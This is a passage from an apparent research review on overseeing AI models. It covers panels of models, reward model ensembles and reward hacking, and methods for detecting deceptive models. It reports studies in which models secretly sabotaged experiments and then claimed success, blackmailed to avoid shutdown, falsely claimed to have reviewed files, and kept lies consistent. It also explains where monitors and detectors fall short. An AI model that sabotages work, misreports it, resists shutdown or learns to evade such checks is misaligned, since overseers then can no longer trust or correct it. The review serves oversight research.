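For two texts with similarity s, the shares are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The effective number ranges from 2 for unrelated texts, whose shares are 0.5 each, to 1 for identical texts, whose shares are 1 and 0. If the similarity is 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats, and the effective number is 1.38.

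The sixteen models produced an average of 1.69 effective readings per case, compared with 1.43 for sixteen texts from a single model. The other fifteen models therefore seemed to add little, though this comparison somewhat understates their contribution. The single model's texts came from runs that listed the possible therapeutic approaches in different orders, which added variety, while the sixteen models in each run were all given the same order.

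Variety was no higher in the seven cases designed to have several reasonable interpretations (an average of 1.68) than in the other eight (1.70). The averages differed more by type of problem, from 1.63 for trauma to 1.77 for depression.

The main hypothesis that Vega-Barbas and colleagues registered in advance was that some models consistently differ from the group more than others, and the results supported it. The researchers added the single-model comparison and the test of openness only later. The openness test is also hard to interpret. The clinician who wrote the cases decided which ones were open and nobody checked those labels, so either the measure doesn't detect openness or the labels are inaccurate.

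The similarity of the texts is another reason not to read 1.69 as fewer than two opinions. It averaged about 0.9, which is natural when every model discusses the same patient in the same format. Suppose eight models recommend one treatment in identical words and eight recommend the opposite, also in identical words. If the two texts have a similarity of 0.9, the effective number is only 1.22, although the panel is evenly divided.

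The study's own data suggest this is a real problem. In a typical run, about 11 of the 16 models chose the most popular therapeutic approach and the rest chose others. Yet the effective number was nearly the same in the runs with the least agreement on an approach (1.70) as in those with the most (1.64). Vega-Barbas and colleagues conclude that shared approaches don't explain why the texts are so similar, but the same figures could mean that the measure barely changes when the approaches differ.

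Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, raise a similar concern about research on models' creative writing. They found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained after they accounted for this. To find out whether models recommend different things, an overseer should compare the recommendations themselves.

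### Do models share one moral outlook?

Comparisons of models' choices and stated reasons also suggest that the models have similar values. For *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions based on different moral concerns. Models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families most often chose actions based on care or fairness and rarely chose those based on loyalty or sanctity. The researchers say this roughly matches the morality common in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Some of the pattern may arise because the options GPT-4o wrote represented care and fairness better than sanctity.

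Models also give more similar reasons than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral scenarios and asked which moral principles made an action wrong. Pairs of frontier models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, and pairs of people 88%. On everyday scenarios, the overlap in the principles they chose (the number both respondents chose divided by the number either chose) averaged 0.69 between frontier models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models. Several models that agree may therefore add fewer independent moral considerations than the same number of people would.

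In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the ten most common values in models' explanations made up 82% of all their value mentions, compared with 35% for the top ten in people's explanations. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The similarity has limits. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a survey based on the same theory of moral concerns that Jotautaitė and colleagues used. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of Americans, and more capable models differed more. Zhang and colleagues also found differences between developers' models in the scenarios where models disagreed. For example, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. Models can share a broad ranking of values and still differ in how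 strongly they hold them, which would matter most when two values are closely balanced.

The format of a question can also make models disagree. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models which of two values mattered more and let them answer "equal" or "depends". Models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. If two models that would have said "depends" have to choose one value, they may choose differently, and an overseer would see a conflict of values where neither model has a firm preference. Offering a neutral answer would avoid this.

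### When several answers are defensible

When models disagree on a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, but when a question has several defensible answers, every model may understand the situation and answer reasonably. However capable the models are, an overseer may still need a person to decide, because someone has to be accountable for the choice or because users should be treated consistently.

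An overseer can read the models' reasons to find out what kind of disagreement it is. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) proposes sorting cases by whether models reason alike and whether they reach the same conclusion. If they describe a case in the same way but reach different conclusions, they may be weighing values differently. If they cite different rules, whoever wrote the rules should say which one takes priority and run the same cases again. If the models then agree, the wording of the rules was probably the cause. The reasons are only a clue, because a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

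A model that disagrees with all the others deserves a closer look, but whether a model is the outlier depends on which others are in the panel. In an earlier panel of three models, GPT-4o's interpretations of the psychotherapy cases differed most from the others in 67% of runs. Among the sixteen models, they differed most in only 20% of runs, because the larger panel included models that differed even more.

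Agreement between models is evidence only that they apply the rule or weigh the values in the same way when asked the question in this form. It doesn't show that the rules are consistent or that people would accept the answer. An overseer can search the rules for conflicts, and can test whether people accept the answers by asking a varied group to judge some of the cases on which the models agree.

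## Does disagreement among reward models stop a policy from exploiting them?

Comparing several reward models makes them harder to exploit, but doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a flaw they all share. A reward model is trained to score outputs as people would, and the policy is the model that developers train to get high scores from it. Shared flaws do more damage during training than when an overseer only compares answers, because training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward models all overrate.

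### How a policy exploits a learned score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A network learned to give each clip a reward r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

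If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, people should prefer A 73% of the time. The policy was then trained on the predicted rewards, so people had to judge less than 1% of its behaviour. Language model developers use the same method with pairs of written responses.

The learned reward is only an estimate of what people want. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that such reward hacking in text can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated responses that score well but people dislike. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls.

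Tracking true quality throughout training would require many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels comparisons, smaller reward models learn from them, and researchers track the gold score as a policy is trained to maximise a smaller model's score. Larger reward models and more data reduced over-optimisation but didn't remove it. Researchers still use this method. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters.

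### Choosing which comparisons to show people

Christiano and colleagues first used disagreement to save human effort, much as in query by committee. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would judge, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

On some tasks, this selection method led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and said that a better system would estimate how much it could learn from each answer. Continuing to collect comparisons during training clearly helped, since the Pong failure appeared when they stopped.

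Language models gave similar results. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should compare, and found no significant improvement over random choice. On artificial data, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors, which probably explains the result. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a related method on newer models, selecting pairs by the policy's uncertainty and then by the gap in reward scores within each pair, and found random selection hard to beat.

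### Three ways to combine the scores

Disagreement can also change the reward itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining an ensemble's scores:

1. Take the mean.
2. Take the lowest score.
3. Take the mean and subtract λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Imagine three reward models scoring a good answer and two exploits, with λ set to 0.5:

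| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Exploit that fools two models | 4.0, 4.0, −1.0 | 2.33 | −1.0 | −0.44 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 4.00 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

Averaging the three reward models' scores ranks an exploit that two of them wrongly score highly above the good answer, because the two high scores outweigh the low one. Both conservative rules reject that exploit. But when all three models share the flaw, their scores for the exploit are as close together as their scores for the good answer, so every rule picks the exploit.

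Conservative rules can also reject good work. If one model wrongly scored an excellent answer −1, using the lowest score would penalize that answer just as it penalizes the exploit.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are closely related. They start from this formula:

combined reward = −β ln[average of exp(−r/β)]

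A very large β gives the mean score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest. The variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β), approximates the full formula. It is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution but can be far off otherwise. For the exploit that fools two models, with β = 0.25, the full formula gives −0.73 and the variance penalty gives −8.8, even though no model scored the exploit below −1.

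The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. With five, the typical error is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is even harder to estimate from so few scores. Their argument is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show which rule works best in training.

### The first tests on language models

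Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, built from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the order of the data and the starting weights of the part that outputs the score. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

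The first experiments used best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. With n as high as 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. The conservative rules showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation when labels were flipped.

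Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it changes the policy itself. The conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Disagreement also worked as a warning during training. Without flipped labels, the variance among the reward models almost tripled when the policy optimised their mean. With flipped labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. An overseer could watch for such a rise, but low variance is less reassuring once the penalty is in use. The penalty trains the policy to avoid responses on which the reward models disagree, so they are likely to agree on any exploits that remain.

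### Why different pretraining helps

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using comparisons made by people. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, and writing news summaries consistent with the source.

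The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. The largest averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining chose differently more than half the time. Disagreement grew as a policy trained on one of the models.

To find out where the differences between reward models came from, Eisenstein and colleagues took the response that one reward model scored highest and had the others score it. Models that shared the first model's pretraining scored the response much higher than models that didn't. Pretraining shapes which features of a text a network can easily represent, so reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same responses. Changing only the fine-tuning seed leaves most of these shared errors in place.

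Ensembles with different pretraining therefore did better. With the largest reward models choosing among several Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy:

- 85.3% of the time with a single reward model
- 87.3% with an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning
- 90% with an ensemble that differed in pretraining

Both ensembles in this comparison averaged their reward models' scores. Differences between rules for combining scores were generally small, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Taking the lowest score was worse overall, although the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean for smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

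A larger reward model picked the winning summaries. It was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, also favoured the ensembles. It detected more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

### Exploits that survived

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified several habits that policies developed even when they trained on an ensemble with different pretraining:

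- About half of the helpful replies came to contain lists, compared with roughly 8% of the replies in the human comparisons.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- A measure of how much those summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less specific but gave them fewer chances to contradict the source.

People preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries. All the reward models learned this preference, and the policy responded by writing summaries far longer than those in the training data. Ensembles are often uncertain when good and bad responses are hard to tell apart, but they can agree about responses unlike any they have seen, because every member extends the same pattern to them.

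Coste and colleagues may have had better results partly because labels flipped at random don't favour any particular style. Human raters may consistently prefer length or lists, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

### Finding exploits and asking for help

More recent work suggests that disagreement is informative mainly about unusual responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of only −0.05 between two reward models' disagreement and a response's gold score for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the models. A penalty for disagreement may therefore mostly add noise until the policy starts producing unusual responses.

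Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement to find exploits by rewarding a policy for responses that one reward model scored high and a second scored low. This exposed flaws in leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the reward model.

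The researchers then added about 1,000 such responses to the training data as examples of bad answers and repeated the process. Policies could train on the repaired reward models for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell below that of the original model. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training, and it can still miss an exploit that both reward models score highly.

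A reward model's uncertainty can also show when to consult a better judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that the spread of an ensemble's scores can be misleading. If one reward model gives two responses scores of 1 and 2 and another gives them 5 and 6, the scores differ greatly, but both models prefer the second response by the same margin. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by training each pair's scores to add up to about zero. Xu and colleagues instead trained one model to compare two responses directly, and measured its uncertainty by how far each pair was from the training data.

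On a benchmark designed to test whether style distracts reward models, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 81.9% when the most uncertain 44% of pairs were sent to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model. Accuracy was 77.1% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and 88.1% when it judged all pairs.

The benefit was smaller when a policy was trained this way. With about 18% of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on a set of difficult prompts was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when the comparisons were selected at random and 28.1% when none were sent.

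Other researchers continue to build uncertainty into the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the lowest-score rule to a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers rewards when an ensemble disagrees or human ratings vary, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, so they don't show that the method would work for language models.

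### Panels of AI judges

Developers can also have language models score responses against written criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a score as the sum of true quality, the judging model's biases and random noise. A policy can then raise its score by exploiting those biases, for example by writing longer or more flattering responses.

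Adding judges helps less than we would expect from their number, as with the frontier judges discussed earlier. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that errors in a panel of nine AI judges were so correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

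To explain what this means for optimisation, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) divides each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. If each part has a variance of 1, the average score of J judges has an error variance of 1 + 1/J. Going from one judge to five reduces this variance from 2 to 1.2, but no number of judges can bring it below 1. Disagreement reflects only the judges' individual errors, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no other measure based on the judges' scores alone can reveal the shared part either. Similarly, taking more samples from one model can't reveal its misconceptions.

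Choosing from more candidates makes the remaining error more dangerous, because the highest-scoring response is likely to be one the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the expected overestimate grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that limit by about 73%.

In a test on school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers from a small model. The panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. Using the judges' lowest score or penalising variance in their scores was not clearly better than using the mean. The test had only 120 problems, and just 3% of the model's answers were correct, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between these rules.

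Detecting shared errors requires evidence from outside the panel. A stronger AI judge can provide some, but its own mistakes will look the same as mistakes shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended work, an overseer would do better to have people keep checking high-scoring responses as training continues, including those the panel agrees on.

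## Does a deceptive model give itself away by contradicting itself?

A deceptive model sometimes contradicts itself, but an overseer can't count on it. Running a task ten times will often expose a model that deceives in only some runs, but not one that deceives the same way every time. Asking different questions whose answers have to fit together is a harder test of a false story, but honest models also give inconsistent answers to such questions.

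### Why lies might differ, and why they might not

Repeated samples from a model are like suspects whom police question separately, since no sample can see what another says. Truthful suspects can each describe what happened, but liars need to have agreed on a story. A false story also has to fit any facts the overseer can check. Suppose an agent deletes a file and hides the deletion. If each run picks one of two excuses with equal probability, the chance that ten runs all give the same excuse is 1 in 512.

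But the samples come from the same weights and the same prompt, so they can match without any communication between runs. An excuse that is likely in one run is just as likely in the others, and if one excuse is much more likely than the rest, all ten runs may well give it. Lies in answer to a yes-or-no question can't contradict each other, because there is only one false answer, and a model that leaves something out makes no claim for another run to contradict.

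Semantic entropy measures indecision, but a model that knows the truth and has a reason to hide it may not be undecided. Its lies can then be as consistent as the honest errors that a model repeats across samples.

### Occasional and settled misconduct

The value of repeating a task depends on how often the model misbehaves on it. Let q be the share of runs with misconduct. If the runs are independent, the chance that ten of them include both good and bad behaviour is:

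1 − q¹⁰ − (1 − q)¹⁰

| q | All ten runs behave well | Runs differ | All ten runs misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 96% | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repeated runs are most likely to reveal a difference when the model misbehaves about half the time. For a 95% chance of seeing one, an overseer would need 299 runs if the model misbehaved 1% of the time and 74 if it misbehaved 96% of the time.

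Disagreement between runs also doesn't show which runs are dishonest. If nine runs agree and the tenth doesn't, the tenth could be a rare lie or a rare honest answer. If q is 96%, a majority vote would almost always return the dishonest answer.

### Published rates of deception

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found rates of deception across nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents play a game in which each chooses one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't share it, and the fourth is a "death room". Only one agent knows which room that is. Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times. A run counted as deceptive if, for example, the informed agent proposed the death room to another agent, lied about what it knew or kept quiet.

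Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated an AI company whose research agent had objected to a planned experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it zeroed out a file needed for training, then reported that the training had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 made a hidden change in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in a total of 200 runs.

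Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports earlier simulations in which models used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Blackmail does not always involve deception, but the rates show how consistently models can misbehave.

| Model | Behaviour | Source | Share of runs | Chance that ten runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Hidden sabotage | Lynch and colleagues | 5% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Deception in the game | Casey and colleagues | 6% | 46% |
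| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hidden sabotage | Lynch and colleagues | 55% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Blackmail | Anthropic | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Deception in the game | Casey and colleagues | 90% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail | Anthropic | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 | Deception in the game | Casey and colleagues | 100% | 0% |

The rates near 0% and 100% are uncertain. A model that deceived in all 49 games might have a true rate as low as 93%, in which case a set of ten runs would include at least one without deception about half the time. A model that sabotaged 5% of its runs would have a 36% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They also developed their scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

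We can also infer little about ordinary work from these rates. Agents in the game were told to maximise their score, and the informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model might take deception less seriously in a game.

Small changes to the prompt can greatly change how often a model deceives. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 100% to 18%. Repeating the original game would never have shown Opus 5 behaving differently, but running each version five times almost certainly would have. An overseer may therefore learn more by varying the situation than by repeating it. This doesn't always work, since Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived at high rates in both versions. A model can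 also have good reasons to act differently when the situation changes, so the overseer still has to judge whether the difference is suspicious.

### False reports that look like true ones

The calculation assumes that an overseer can tell a deceptive run from an honest one, which may be impossible from the agent's own report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files and compared each model's reports with records of the files it had opened. In 36% of 1,140 runs, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything. The rate ranged from 8% for Grok 4.6 to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Smyth and colleagues do not infer intent, and some of these claims may have been honest mistakes.

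A false claim to have read every file looks the same as a true one. GPT-5.6 Sol opened every file in 41% of runs, falsely claimed to have done so in 34%, didn't mention the unopened files in 22% and admitted to them in 3%. If these rates applied to a single task, ten runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one with a false claim and one without, but only a 26% chance of including a report that admitted to unopened files.

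The rate of false claims differed greatly between the study's five tasks, so averaging over tasks makes repeated runs look more useful than they are. A model that made false claims in every run of one task and in no runs of another would have an average rate of 50%, yet ten runs of either task would all agree.

The reports could still differ on what the agents found. In runs with a false claim, agents missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% in runs where they opened every file. If one report included a serious defect and another omitted it, an overseer would have a reason to investigate, though careless reading could cause the same difference.

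Comparing one report with the record of the same run is much simpler. If an agent says it read 100 files and the record shows 60, the overseer doesn't need a second run. The comparison requires a record that the agent can't alter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a 2026 hacking incident and found clear evidence of faked tool use in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues.

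### Follow-up questions

Follow-up questions can expose what a model left out of its account. In one of Lynch and colleagues' transcripts, Gemini's summary didn't mention the file of zeros. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary omitted any local changes, Gemini disclosed what it had done.

Questions can also prompt a more direct lie. In the original version of the game, the informed agent was classified as making a false statement in only one of 392 runs. When the other agents knew that someone was informed, the number rose to 42, 28 of them with Grok 4.6 as the informed agent. In nearly all of them, the informed agent denied having the information when asked.

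Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, measured whether a second lie fits the first. They instructed models to give false answers and keep their story straight, then asked a related question later in the same conversation. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Model | First answers that were lies | Lied again when asked a follow-up | Second lies that fitted the first | First lies followed by a matching lie |
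|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 383 | 91% | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 309 | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| o1-preview | 178 | 47% | 60% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 543 | 8% | 52% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 463 | 7% | 47% | 3% |

Llama and Gemini mostly stopped lying when asked again, so a single follow-up question would have cast doubt on nearly all their lies. The same question would have missed about two-thirds of the lies from o1 and GPT-4o.

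These models are old, and they lied because the researchers told them to, so the results don't show how well a current model would maintain a lie that nobody told it to tell. The models could also see their first answer when they gave the second. Asking the questions in separate conversations would be a harder test, because the model would have to produce the same lie again without seeing its first answer.

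### Questions whose answers must fit together

Repeating a question tests whether a model gives the same answer again, while asking different but related questions tests whether its answers could all be true. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong, and an overseer can tell this without knowing how good the team is.

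Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this into a general method. An overseer looks for questions whose true answers must satisfy some rule, then checks whether the model's answers do. Fluri et al. tested two OpenAI models on forecasts about future events and scored each violation from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2. For negation, a score above 0.2 means the model's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

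| Check | What the rule requires | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A sporting record never gets worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

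Repeating the same question would have missed most of these problems. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large violations.

They suggest that such checks could also catch lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. A model that hides a failed test, for example, might also have to give false answers about how many tests it ran, how long they took and what it changed afterwards. If the overseer asks about these in separate conversations, the model has to work out what its lie implies each time without seeing its other answers.

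A contradiction is still weak evidence of deception, because models that aren't deceptive also contradict themselves. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any person, by rotating and mirroring 200,000 positions in ways that made no difference to the game. The program's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An overseer who finds a contradiction therefore still has to find out whether it is a mistake or a lie.

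Passing the checks is also weak evidence of honesty. A model that reasons carefully from one false claim can give consistent answers, and the overseer will catch it only when an answer conflicts with a known fact. Models may get better at particular checks without becoming more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. An overseer should therefore hold back some kinds of question.

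### Looking for consistent beliefs inside the model

If a model's hidden states show what it takes to be true, an overseer could compare them with what it says. The difficulty is finding the right pattern without already knowing which statements the model believes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed using logical consistency to find it. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

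1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Save the model's hidden states for both versions. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself is no longer an obvious difference.
3. Train a probe that turns each hidden state into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.
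4. Choose the probe that makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could meet that condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is low. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

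The probe's training uses no correct answers. Across ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one option. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

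Their most relevant test for deception put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe could therefore recover correct answers that the model no longer gave, although copying mistakes from a prompt is not necessarily deception.

### Many things besides knowledge are consistent

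The objection to contrast-consistent search is that features other than truth also satisfy its rules. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy them perfectly. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters. If it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that do, and the reverse for all others, its loss is exactly 0. The proof shows only that such a probe is possible. The probe that the method finds depends on which feature stands out most in the hidden states.

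To test this, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe was supposed to detect whether each review was positive. Its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in many training runs it learned to identify the added word perfectly instead.

A more realistic version added a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probe then learned Alice's opinion. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that after the method removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

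This matters for deception because a model's hidden states may represent several points of view at once. What the overseer expects to hear, or what a character in a story believes, can be as logically consistent as what the model itself takes to be true. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a simulated character.

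### Looking for signs of lying

Another approach looks for a difference between lying and being wrong. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained one copy of GPT-2 to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, in which case it gave a wrong answer. A second copy, trained only on the wrong answers, gave the same false statements without having learned the true ones.

Nyoma measured how much of the variation in the hidden states lay outside their eight main directions. This "residual rank" was 0.165 when the first copy lied and 0.077 when the other copy gave the same wrong answers. The idea is that holding back a known answer leaves more competing activity in the network.

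The same measure worked on three newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Nyoma told them to give false answers as part of a role-play and compared each lie with the model's honest answer to the same question. The lie had the higher residual rank in all 92 pairs, and also in all 35 pairs from a bluffing game in which two of the models invented their own lies. Telling them to make the lies sound natural didn't hide the difference.

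An overseer would rarely have such pairs, because assembling them requires already knowing which answer is honest and which is a lie. Without them, the overseer may not be able to use the measure to tell lying from uncertainty. On the smallest of the newer models, honest but invented answers also had a higher residual rank than correct ones (0.208 compared with 0.176). Longer prompts raise the measure too. Nyoma controlled for prompt length on one model and could still distinguish the lies, but a similar control on a related probe gave conflicting results for another model, Phi-3.

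All these lies also followed an instruction or a goal that called for lying. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested whether this matters in Llama 3.1 70B, using some prompts that told the model to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive. Probes trained on the uninstructed lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. An overseer who trains a detector on instructed lies would need it to work in the other direction, where the AUROC was 0.918. Probes trained on instructed lies also did no better than chance at telling whether an uninstructed lie was an invention or an omission.

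An AUROC of 0.918 is much higher than semantic entropy could reach if a model told the same lie ten times, so hidden states can provide evidence that repeated sampling can't. But neither study tested a model that had been rewarded in training for hiding the signal. Nyoma leaves open whether a model could learn to hide the signal while keeping the knowledge it was concealing.

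## Can comparing several models limit the harm one deceptive model can do?

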